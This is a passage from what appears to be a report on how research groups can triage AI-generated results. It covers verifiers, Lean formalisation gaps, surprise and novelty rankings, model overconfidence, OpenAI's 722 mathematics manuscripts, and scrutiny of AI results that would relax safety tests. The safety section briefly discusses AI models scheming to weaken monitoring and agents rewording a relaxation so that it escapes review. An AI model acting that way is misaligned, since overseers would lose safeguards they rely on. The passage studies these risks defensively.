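In a more realistic test on the competition problems, Nie and colleagues set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions, with at most a 10% chance of exceeding the 5% limit. OSVerify then rejected 2 of the 50 valid solutions in Putnam100 and 45 of the 58 invalid ones. Voting rejected nothing, because at least two of those 100 other valid solutions had received all 16 negative votes. This is good evidence that OSVerify's advantage doesn't come only from choosing thresholds afterwards, but there was no such test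 for research-level proofs.

A research group would find that test hard to repeat. The same rule needs at least 45 known valid results to guarantee a 5% limit. If only 2% of the group's proofs are valid, staff would have to read about 2,250 proofs to find 45, which would take more than 22 weeks. The group could use valid proofs from elsewhere, but a threshold set on those proofs might not work for its own agents' proofs.

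Nie and colleagues deliberately used models weaker than the best available, to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve. The absolute figures are therefore weak evidence of what a current frontier model could do. The advantage over voting might also be smaller with a stronger model, since voting improved when gpt-5-mini replaced gpt-oss-120b.

Benchmark labels can be wrong too. Experts had labelled 42 of the Hard2Verify solutions valid, but Nie and colleagues rechecked them and found that five were invalid, including one that proved only half of what the problem required. Under the original labels, a filter that correctly rejected those five would have had five false rejections, a serious distortion when the limit allows only one or two.

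Outside benchmarks, OSVerify has also used frontier models to find nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions remained valid after corrections. A group that discarded every manuscript with a confirmed mistake would have lost 11 sound main results, so groups should sometimes send a proof back for repair instead of rejecting it. Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss in these papers.

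### The gap between a claim and its check

A formal check can be more reliable than OSVerify, but only for the statement it is given. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the *claim* that the researcher states, the *artefact* that the software runs (a formal theorem, script or simulation), and the *verdict* that the software outputs. A trustworthy tool gives a verdict that is reliable for the artefact, but it does not establish that the artefact matches the claim.

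A paper may claim that a drug lowers blood pressure in everyone who started treatment, while the agent's script includes only the patients who finished. The statistics software will calculate the p-value correctly, but for a different question. In mathematics, Lean sometimes defines the smallest element of an empty set of numbers as zero, so an object that doesn't exist can look well defined. Eigner and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation into Lean is faithful to the original text.

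*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) counts 11 answers that an OpenAI model produced to geometry problems that were open when the test began. Two of them exploited missing conditions in the written problems. In one, setting a constant to zero made an equation impose no real condition. Lean accepted the proofs of both answers, and an AI judge correctly found that the Lean statements matched the written problems, but the written problems weren't what mathematicians had meant to ask. A group that counted every accepted proof as a success would have been wrong about two of the 11.

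The framework proposed by Eigner and colleagues tries to make such mismatches visible:

1. A person states the claims, and the system freezes their wording before any tool runs.
2. Several tools check each claim. The AI writes a new version for each tool from the frozen wording, because translating one tool's code into another's would copy any misreading.
3. The AI translates each artefact literally back into ordinary language, so that someone can compare it with the claim.
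4. An auditor, which may be another AI, looks for differences. One of its tests changes a single assumption and reruns the check. If the check still passes when that assumption should matter, the artefact probably never used it.
5. A person settles the differences and accepts or rejects the verdicts.

Eigner and colleagues suggest using the records to decide which claims people should check first. A claim needs attention if it has two plausible readings that could give different answers, its back-translation matches only partly, the tools give conflicting results, a result is refuted or inconclusive, or the auditor finds a serious difference. A claim needs less attention if different kinds of tool have proved it and every back-translation matches exactly.

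They admit that these signals have a blind spot: "a claim misread the same way by every tool will look clean". The risk is greater in their system because one AI model writes every tool's version and all the back-translations. Using three tools doesn't remove the problem of correlated errors if one model interprets the claim for all three.

They ran the system on a single example with two claims. The first was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, and all three tools confirmed it. The second was that the maximum of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.368, so the system split the claim into an exact reading and a rounded one. Two tools refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. The third tool was inconclusive on both.

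The proposed signals would send both claims to a person. The second could be interpreted in two ways, and one tool's proof of the first depended on a step that the tool hadn't checked. The signals therefore saved no reading in this example, though two claims are far too few to estimate how often the signals would save any. Eigner and colleagues didn't run the audit on the example, and they haven't measured how many mismatches the framework finds or how much time it takes. They propose a test set of claims with known verdicts as the next step. It should include claims that the AI tends to misread, or it won't test the blind spot.

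### Ranking by surprise

Filters for validity don't show which valid results deserve attention first. AutoDiscovery, described in the first section, uses surprise for this. If the model answers "true" k out of n times before seeing the findings and m out of n times afterwards, its beliefs about θ, the chance that the hypothesis is true, are

prior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

posterior = Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + 2n − k − m).

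*Bayesian surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

D(posterior ‖ prior) = ∫ posterior(θ) · ln[posterior(θ) / prior(θ)] dθ.

The first section's example has a surprise of about 2.4. The original system would have given the result a score of zero if the answers had instead gone from 6 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, because the average belief would have risen from 0.58 to 0.77 without crossing 0.5.

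In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the divergence with the change in average belief, which is easier to interpret, and the all-or-nothing cut-off with a continuous score. They also found that yes-or-no answers exaggerate a model's beliefs, so the model now chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or declines to comment.

The formula combines the two sets of answers, which matters because a model asked what it believes after reading a result may answer from that result alone. In one test, GPT-4o began with an average belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 supporting and 25 opposing statements, its answers averaged 0.51, as if it had no earlier opinion, while the formula gave 0.74.

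To test the measure, Agarwal and colleagues ran the system with four different goals and asked people with postgraduate training in science or engineering to rate the hypotheses it found. These are the average ratings, where 1 would mean that every rater said yes:

| What the system searched for | Surprising | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Hypotheses the model called surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
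| Hypotheses the model called interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Hypotheses the model called useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the change in belief worked much better than asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising. People's ratings of interest and usefulness barely changed with what the system had searched for, so they couldn't distinguish one method from another. Groups that want to rank results by interest or usefulness may have the same problem. The study didn't test whether the surprising results were more likely to be true or to matter to later work.

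### Ranking by novelty

Novelty is harder to rate because it depends on what others have already published. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-generated research proposals and papers on language technology and related topics. In an earlier study, experts had rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their experts to assume that each document copied existing work and to look for the source.

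Each document received a score from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy of an existing method). Gupta and Pruthi then asked the suspected sources' authors to confirm scores of 4 or 5. The authors confirmed the scores for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure was 36% with the cases where the authors couldn't be reached. The confirmed cases included two of the four proposals that the earlier study had published as examples. One of the two had renamed a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph" and otherwise followed an existing paper step by step.

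Experts who look for copying may overestimate it, and source authors lowered four of the scores by at least two points. The source authors may also have been inclined to see their own ideas in other people's work. The study shows that a proposal can be rated novel just because the reader hasn't seen the earlier paper. It doesn't show that AI copies more than people do, because it had no human-written proposals for comparison.

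Automatic checks did poorly. The system that generated most of the proposals already searched for similar papers and discarded any close match, but this removed only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and tested whether several tools could detect them:

| Method | Copies detected |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
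| GPT-4o, searching an academic database | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching an academic database | 51.3% |
| OpenScholar, a literature search system (36 copies) | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker (36 copies) | 0% |

The models could usually recognise a copy when given the original, so the main difficulty was finding the original. Newer models with better search may do much better. But each copy came from a single paper, which should make it easier to trace than a proposal that mixes several. Every document in the test was a copy, so the test didn't measure how often these tools would wrongly flag original work.

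A research group can assess novelty more usefully by asking a model or a reader to name the closest earlier work and explain what the new result adds, rather than to give a novelty score. A reader can check that answer. If the answer includes no closely related work, the group should treat the novelty as unconfirmed.

### Can a model's confidence guide triage?

A model's stated confidence is an appealing risk score because it is easy to obtain. Khaitan and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence before it starts work predicts its success on open geometry problems. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or had faulty wording, 87 remained.

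| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The average stated chance was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved only nine problems (10.3%). Forecasting 50% for every problem would have given a smaller average squared error. The stated chances still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 23.5% of the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75%, and 7.1% of the rest.

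If the group had attempted only those 17, it would have found four of the nine solutions with about a fifth of the attempts. But with only nine successes, a gap this large in the same direction would have appeared about 7% of the time even if confidence had been unrelated to success. Some of the solved problems also shared a method, so the successes aren't fully independent. The finding is promising for choosing which problems an agent should attempt, but it doesn't show which finished proofs readers should check.

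The evidence on finished answers is less encouraging. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six AI companies on questions whose supporting evidence was hard to find. The models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers, so staff who read only the answers below 80 would have missed those errors. Only 9% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence below 50. In *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of images from the life sciences, models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and no model was right more than 30% of the time on answers it rated 4 or 5.

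These tests used difficult questions, and models may be better calibrated on routine work. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of diverse tasks, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, as people's does.

A research group therefore shouldn't use stated confidence as ρ, the chance that a result is right, in the theory section's formulas. In the 80–89% band, the geometry model's average forecast was 82.5%, but it solved only three of the eight problems. Taking such figures literally would leave many wrong results unchecked. The group could still test whether confidence ranks results well by recording it for a random sample and comparing it with what careful readers find. If it does, the group could replace the stated numbers with the error rates observed at each confidence level.

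### Error rates by type of statement

A group can also rank results without asking the model anything, by measuring which types of statement are most often wrong. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe an AI system from the company Edison Scientific that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours before writing reports. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to test each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the system's code or sources. The published percentages imply these counts:

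| Type of statement | Statements | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis (interpretation combining the two) | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| Total | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Staff who checked only the 19 synthesis statements would encounter 8 of the 21 inaccurate statements, compared with about 4 if they checked 19 statements at random. The synthesis statements are also likely to include the conclusions that later work uses. If so, they would rank near the top by both consequence and chance of error.

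Some of the synthesis errors may come from the analysis and literature statements that the syntheses rely on. If each synthesis relied on one statement of each type, and their errors were independent, both statements would be right about 70% of the time. The observed accuracy of 58% is lower, which could mean that interpretation adds errors, but 19 synthesis statements are too few to tell. Experts may also disagree more often about an interpretation than about a calculation.

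Mitchener and colleagues evaluated their own company's system and chose three reports they considered representative, so the same rates may not apply to other groups' agents. But the method is easy to copy. When staff read a random sample of results, they can label each statement by type and record whether it was right. About 100 statements were enough here to suggest where errors concentrate, and a group can repeat the exercise whenever it changes its agents. The group would still need to read some statements of the two more reliable types, because those types included 13 of the 21 inaccurate statements.

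## Case reports from AI-generated mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-generated manuscripts in one day. Mathematicians had to decide which to read without knowing which proofs were valid, whereas benchmark designers know this about their own proofs.

### From 4,000 problems to 722 manuscripts

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model during an internal evaluation. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it published the results it judged significant enough. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The average result used about as much computing power as three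 hours of ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI's selection was already a form of triage, but outsiders can't tell how well it worked. The 372 families correspond to about 9% of the problems posed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company released no data on which problems the model failed to solve. Those data would help readers judge the successes, because more wrong proofs would have slipped through OpenAI's filtering if the model had produced many than if it had rarely been wrong.

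Reading all 722 manuscripts was infeasible. It would take one person about ten years at three days per paper, the rate Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed for their agents' drafts. Three days is probably too few, since many of the manuscripts are over 100 pages long. They also cover more fields than any one person could referee.

OpenAI said it wanted "to push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics", according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished articles, and warned that some results without a formal proof could be flawed. It also promised workshops and conferences on the results, and better citations and explanations in future releases. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" and objected to leaving human checks until after publication,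 according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

### What a Lean proof certifies

OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for some of the results, but published counts differ. Hindustan Times counted 127 of the 372 problems at release, or 34%. Eigner and colleagues cite the repository's figure of about 42% of "top-line results", and Information Age (2026) gives 300 main results. The last two figures agree if the 42% is a share of the 719 manuscripts. But 300 would be 81% of the 372 problems, so the percentage depends heavily on which total is used. The count also depends on the date, because OpenAI has said it will keep adding formal proofs.

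When Lean accepts a proof, a small program called the kernel has confirmed that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The larger risk is that the formal statement differs from the one in the paper. Eigner and colleagues cite an estimate that used m + 5 derivatives in Lean but m + 4 in the text. They also mention a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mostly on other AIs to check that the meaning was preserved. Many of its formal statements were wrong.

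A formalisation may state a paper's result correctly but prove it differently. Eigner and colleagues call a formalisation *statement-faithful* if it establishes the same claim, and *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's reasoning. An AI that revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it may not keep the original argument, because the kernel doesn't check for it.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The code may be enough for someone who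 only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to reuse the paper's argument still has to check the paper.

Someone reading a Lean proof can therefore skip the formal argument, but should still check the formal statement and its definitions, and make sure that the code adds no unexpected axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps. This can work even for enormous proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody can read that much code, but the non-profit that develops Lean ran it through the checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The hypothesis is short and well known, so experts can compare its formal version with the original. But obscure results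 may need many new definitions, any of which could be wrong.

### One sign error, three manuscripts

On 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, so later accounts often give the total as 719. According to Retraction Watch, a wrong sign had broken an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction that failed for the same reason. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs.

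OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Retraction Watch quotes OpenAI's list of changes, which includes repaired proofs, corrected statements and a change to one obsolete citation. OSVerify found mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints that did not overturn the main conclusions, and some of OpenAI's repairs may resemble the ones those mistakes needed. But Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age that OpenAI amended several papers because mistakes had invalidated their results.

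Accounts also differ on who found the errors. According to Fakti, OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. If an internal audit could find the error within a day, OpenAI could have run it first and published a day later. If outsiders found it, the release worked as OpenAI had hoped, but readers had to do the checking.

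No further withdrawals seem to have been widely reported by late November, but there have been other complaints. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that researchers told The Verge they had found nonsensical explanations, as well as results that others had already published. In *Slopocalypse*, Woit (2026) writes that some of the proofs are "just wrong" but doesn't identify them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. He is most concerned about the results that Lean has not checked.

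Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's verification must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. The strength of this argument depends on how many manuscripts they have read closely, which nobody has counted. Suppose 40 of the roughly 420 manuscripts without Lean proofs contain a serious error. If experts had closely read 30 of the 420, chosen at random, they would have found only about three of the 40. The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised in the first day are 2.4% of the release, but this figure also covers only what people found, so it isn't an error rate.

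### How mathematicians chose what to read

Most mathematicians began with their own field. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae. That is far below the overall figure of 42%, so Lean proofs may be much rarer in some fields than in others. A reader who considered only manuscripts with Lean proofs would have skipped nearly all of Buzzard's sample.

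Even choosing what to read took work. OpenAI's guide to the abstracts was about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said going through it was overwhelming. Woit scrolled through long lists of papers before realising that he had seen only a fraction of them.

Some readers judged the texts by how they were written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. Neither had shown that the mathematics was wrong. With human authors, confused writing often accompanies confused reasoning, but an AI model may write a valid proof badly, so readers who trust their first impression could discard a discovery.

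An AI opinion wasn't an obvious substitute. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". She doesn't say whether it found a specific error, and without one readers can't check its verdict.

The most favourable reactions were about the results' importance. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had proved the new result on the Riemann zeta function would win an instant Fields Medal. Steven Strogatz singled out a faster theoretical method for multiplying matrices, and Michael Douglas of Harvard University spoke of a new era. All three were estimating what the theory section calls V, the value of a result if it is correct. High values are a good reason to check those results early, but they give little information about ρ, the chance that a result is right.

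Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first, given mathematicians' scepticism about AI. Holding back the others for more thorough checks might have avoided the withdrawals, and it would have given readers a shorter, safer list of theorems to build on. But it would also have delayed any valid discoveries among those results, which made up more than half of the release. Someone looking for errors, by contrast, should start with the results that have no Lean proof.

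An independent panel had already advised AI companies on such releases. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, formed after thousands of mathematicians protested about the Navier–Stokes announcement. On 29 September it published recommendations asking companies to:

- release results promptly, through established academic channels where possible;
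- disclose the model, the prompts, the problems attempted and the computing costs;
- avoid using results as marketing;
- stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models.

OpenAI published computing estimates, the number of problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but not the model's name or its prompts. These disclosures would help readers judge the release as a whole, but not decide which manuscript to read first. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said the group had confirmed the results. That appears to be a mistake, because International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them.

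OpenAI handled a later result differently by keeping the proof private. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists was deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof and said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Withholding the proof spares other readers from spending months on it if it is faulty, but leaves only a few people able to find any errors. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians who met in London that week criticised AI companies both for flooding the field with nearly impenetrable papers and for keeping details secret.

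### Problems that were only labelled open

A correct proof can still be a triage failure if people treat an old result as new. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and advanced 11 others. These were the ten problems from the first section that already had published solutions. The Decoder reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

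The model had usefully found papers that Bloom had missed. The mistake was to treat a catalogue label as proof of novelty. A message to Bloom before the announcement would have taken little time and would probably have prevented the error.

The first section discusses a screening of 700 Erdős problems that used Google's Gemini. Eight of the 13 problems classed as addressed already had published solutions, which shows how much a novelty check can matter.

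The same share may not apply to OpenAI's release. Many Erdős problems are obscure, so an old solution can easily go unnoticed, while experts would probably know if someone had already solved a famous problem. The 13 in 700 also can't be compared with OpenAI's 372 families from 4,000 problems, because experts had reviewed the 13 but not most of OpenAI's results.

### Which ranking would have found the sign error?

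Suppose a group of experts had time to read 100 of the 722 manuscripts before the release. They would have most needed to read the manuscript with the sign error, because readers of the two dependent papers might have taken its construction for granted. If the experts had chosen at random, they would have had a 14% chance of reading it.

Choosing by *estimated chance of error* would have helped the experts a little. If they had treated the lack of a Lean proof as a warning and picked at random from the roughly 420 manuscripts without one, their chance would have risen to 24%.

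*Consequence* would have helped more if the group had measured it by how many other manuscripts depended on each result. The 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families, so at most 175 families can have three or more members. If the three withdrawn manuscripts belonged to one family, reading the main paper of every family with at least three members would have included the faulty one. If about 58% of these main papers lacked Lean proofs, setting aside the rest would have left at most about 100, which is all the group could read. The experts would still have had to notice the wrong sign. If the group had measured consequence by fame, the experts would have read the Riemann and matrix results instead, and would have reached the faulty manuscript only if it was about a similarly famous problem.

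Checking for *surprise* might have helped if the sign error had led to a conclusion that experts doubted, but a wrong sign can also appear in the proof of an expected result. Checking for *novelty* would have identified results that were already known, which is a different fault.

*Irreversibility* can matter even for manuscripts that OpenAI can correct in a day. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University suggested that the release had wiped out the entire research programmes of some early-career mathematicians. If a student abandons a thesis because of a proof that later turns out to be wrong, the student won't get the lost months back when the manuscript is withdrawn. A group that ranked results by irreversibility would start with those that overlap with current students' work.

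Selecting manuscripts with many dependents and no Lean proof looks good here partly because the rule was chosen after the error came to light. Only one known error led to the three withdrawals, so it is easy to find a rule that would have caught it. The next error may be in a stand-alone paper or a mistranslated Lean statement. A random sample would be a fairer test. If experts closely read 60 randomly chosen manuscripts without Lean proofs and found no serious errors, the error rate among such manuscripts would probably be below 5%, provided the experts rarely miss errors. At three days per manuscript, the reading would take 20 experts nine working days each.

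## Documents and incident reports on results that would relax safety precautions

Some AI-generated results are about AI safety, and a developer may change its precautions because of them. Suppose one agent studies a year of test records and concludes that the developer can drop a slow safety test because it never catches anything the faster tests miss. Another agent finds a dangerous failure that the current tests miss and recommends a new test.

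One proposal is that people should read a recommendation to drop a test more closely than a recommendation to add one. The same would apply to any AI-generated result that would justify removing a test, safeguard or limit. This rule guides people's attention but doesn't settle what to do if they are still unsure after reading. A separate rule, an *asymmetric burden of proof*, would keep a precaution in place until someone shows that it is unnecessary. A group could adopt either rule without the other.

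### Why relaxations might need closer reading

Wrongly removing a precaution can do more damage than wrongly adding one, and that damage can be harder to reverse. A needless test wastes time until someone drops it, but dropping a necessary one could let a dangerous model out of the laboratory. This makes D, in the theory section's terms, larger, so a check is worthwhile even when an error is less likely. Mistaken removals are also harder to notice, because once nobody runs a test, there is no record of the failures it would have caught. A needless test is easier to spot because its records keep showing that it finds nothing.

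Developers also have reason to want these results to be true, because fewer precautions save time and money. Staff may recheck an analysis that would delay a release but accept one that would bring it forward. Requiring a close reading of analyses that favor an earlier release helps correct this.

The AI that produced the result may also be a poor judge of the question. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people need higher standards of evaluation if AIs might be *scheming*, or deliberately undermining safety work to gain power. A scheming model could benefit from weaker monitoring. Even a model that isn't scheming may share blind spots with the model whose safeguards it is assessing, especially if one is a version of the other.

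How often results that would relax safety precautions are wrong depends partly on how many of the existing precautions are necessary. Suppose agents review 40 safeguards and correctly identify 80% of the redundant ones, but also call 10% of the necessary ones redundant. If 36 of the 40 are necessary, the agents will recommend removing about seven, and more than half of those removals will be mistakes. If 20 are necessary, they will recommend removing 18, and two of those removals will be mistakes.

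### Objections

Needless precautions have drawbacks too, and some make a model worse. Anthropic notes that safety training might make models refuse more tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, warn that fixing one kind of misbehaviour can worsen another. A group that accepted every new precaution without review could therefore make its model less safe. This is a stronger argument against requiring strict proof before relaxing a precaution than against reading the results more closely. A close reading takes a few hours, but a standard of proof that nobody can meet would keep a useless safeguard in place indefinitely.

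Agents or staff could also reword a result to avoid the rule. "Drop the slow test" could become "adopt a more efficient set of tests", which sounds like an addition. A group can reduce this problem by classifying changes by their effects. Staff could run the old and new tests on the same past cases, and treat the change as a relaxation if the new tests let through anything that the old ones stopped. But some improvements would then count as relaxations, such as a new test that catches 30 more failures and misses one that the old test caught. Exempting small losses would avoid this but create another loophole.

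Many small relaxations can add up to a large one. Suppose a monitoring system catches 95% of dangerous actions, and each of ten changes makes it miss 1% of the actions it would otherwise have caught. After all ten, it would catch only 86% and miss almost three times as many as before. None of the ten changes would look important enough for a close reading. The group should compare each change with the original system, not with the latest version, and limit the total loss allowed between full reviews.

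### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, described in its 1986 report how the burden of proof had shifted the night before the launch.

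The forecast was unusually cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had been asked to prove that launching was unsafe, when normally the company had to show that it was safe. The Commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position under pressure from Marshall, to accommodate a major customer.

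The engineers' evidence looked inconclusive partly because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---:|---:|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have had damage only about once in 300 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights was chosen after the accident. Still, a better analysis of the records available at the time would have supported the engineers. When an AI agent argues that a safeguard is unnecessary, a reader should check whether it left out relevant cases.

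NASA had also relaxed its precautions in small steps before the Challenger accident. In July 1985, after serious O-ring damage on an earlier shuttle flight, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to prevent further launches until the problem was resolved. Marshall then waived the constraint for each flight that followed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, criticised NASA for treating each successful flight as evidence that the risk was acceptable.

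In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes part of this account. She argues that the managers followed NASA's normal rules, which required quantitative evidence, and that the engineers' argument did not meet them. If she is right, a rule that requires rigorous evidence must also state what happens when neither side can prove its case.

### Changes at chemical plants

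In 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. After a reactor cracked, workers had installed a temporary pipe to bypass it and keep the plant running. The official inquiry found that nobody had calculated whether the assembly could withstand the forces on it.

Many countries now require chemical companies to follow a *management of change* procedure. The American version is part of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 standard on process safety. Before changing a covered process, a company must consider:

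- the technical basis for the change;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any changes needed to operating procedures;
- how long the change will last;
- who must authorise it.

The company must also inform and train the affected workers before restarting the process.

The standard applies whether a change would strengthen or weaken safety, so nobody can avoid it by presenting a relaxation as an improvement. It exempts only a "replacement in kind", which is a part that meets the original design specification. An AI developer could similarly require a short written review of every change to its safeguards, then use these reviews to decide which changes need a close reading. The developer would spend time on some harmless changes, and staff might start writing the reviews mechanically. Asking how long a change will last is also useful, because temporary exceptions would then expire unless someone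 renewed them.

### Shortening a cancer treatment

Medical researchers face a similar question when they want to shorten an effective treatment. They usually run a non-inferiority trial, the design used in the screening and monitoring trials described earlier. The PERSEPHONE trial (Earl et al., 2019) compared 6 and 12 months of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab in about 4,000 patients. A shorter course should cause fewer side effects, including heart problems, but might let the cancer return.

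Before the trial, the researchers expected 80% of patients on the 12-month course to be alive and free of the disease after four years, and decided that the 6-month course could be up to three percentage points worse. The actual figures were 89.8% for 12 months and 89.4% for 6 months. Severe side effects affected 24% of patients on the longer course and 19% on the shorter one.

The shorter course passed, but the margin was looser in relative terms than planned. The researchers had expected 20% of patients to relapse or die, so a margin of three percentage points would have allowed a 15% increase. The observed rate was only 10.2%, so the same margin allowed a 29% increase. The ratio of the relapse or death rates in the two groups was 1.07, with an upper confidence limit of 1.24. That was below 1.32, the ratio equivalent to the three-point margin at the observed survival rate. At the expected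 survival rate, the margin was equivalent to a ratio of only 1.17, and the shorter course would have failed under that limit.

Pivot and colleagues (2019) report a French trial of the same question, with a ratio of 1.08 and an upper limit of 1.25. That limit exceeded their margin of 1.15, so the trial did not show that the shorter course was non-inferior. The two trials had nearly identical results but reached opposite conclusions, mainly because their margins differed.

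Before an agent analyses the records, a developer that wants to drop a safety test should therefore decide how many additional missed failures it would accept. It should also state whether the limit is a number of percentage points or a proportion. Even a perfect record may not be enough, because if the remaining tests caught all 30 known failures that the slow test had caught, they might still miss up to about 10% of such failures in future.

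### What AI developers require

Several developers now publish rules about the evidence they need before they train or release a model. Some of these rules involve *safety cases*. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as Boisjoly thought NASA's normal procedure did.

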